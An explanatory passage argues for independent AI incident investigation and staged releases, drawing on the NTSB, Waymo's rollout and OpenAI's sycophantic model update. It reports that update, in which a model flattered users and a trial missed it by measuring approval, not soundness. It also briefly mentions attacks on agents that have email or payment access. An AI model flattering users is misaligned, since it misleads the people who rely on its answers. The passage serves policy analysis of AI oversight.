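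General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the Tempe crash, investigators could compare Uber's account with recorded data, but most of what outsiders know about the sycophantic update comes from OpenAI and its employees. Developers also largely decide for themselves whether a new model crosses a risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's borderline assessments "a function of vibes", but judges most of the resulting decisions good. The case for an independent AI investigator is an analogy from what the NTSB found in car crashes.

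### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI argues that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find subtle problems. The arithmetic supports this, since a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations but would occur about ten times in a million real ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also presents the company's experience on the road as a success, stating that those miles taught it how to build AI and that its safety data confirm the lessons.

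This is a good argument for a limited release, but a weaker one for updating everyone at once. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy within three days of real use. But it had already tried the model on a small group, and that trial missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they were sound. Adding users would not have corrected that error unless OpenAI had also looked at different evidence.

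Waymo expanded by city and type of road, so California could bar it from freeways without stopping its service on city streets. An AI developer can expand by the number of users or by what an agent may do. Atlas, for example, has a mode that gives the agent no access to the user's accounts. A developer could release only that mode at first, then add access to email or payments after measuring how often attacks succeed.
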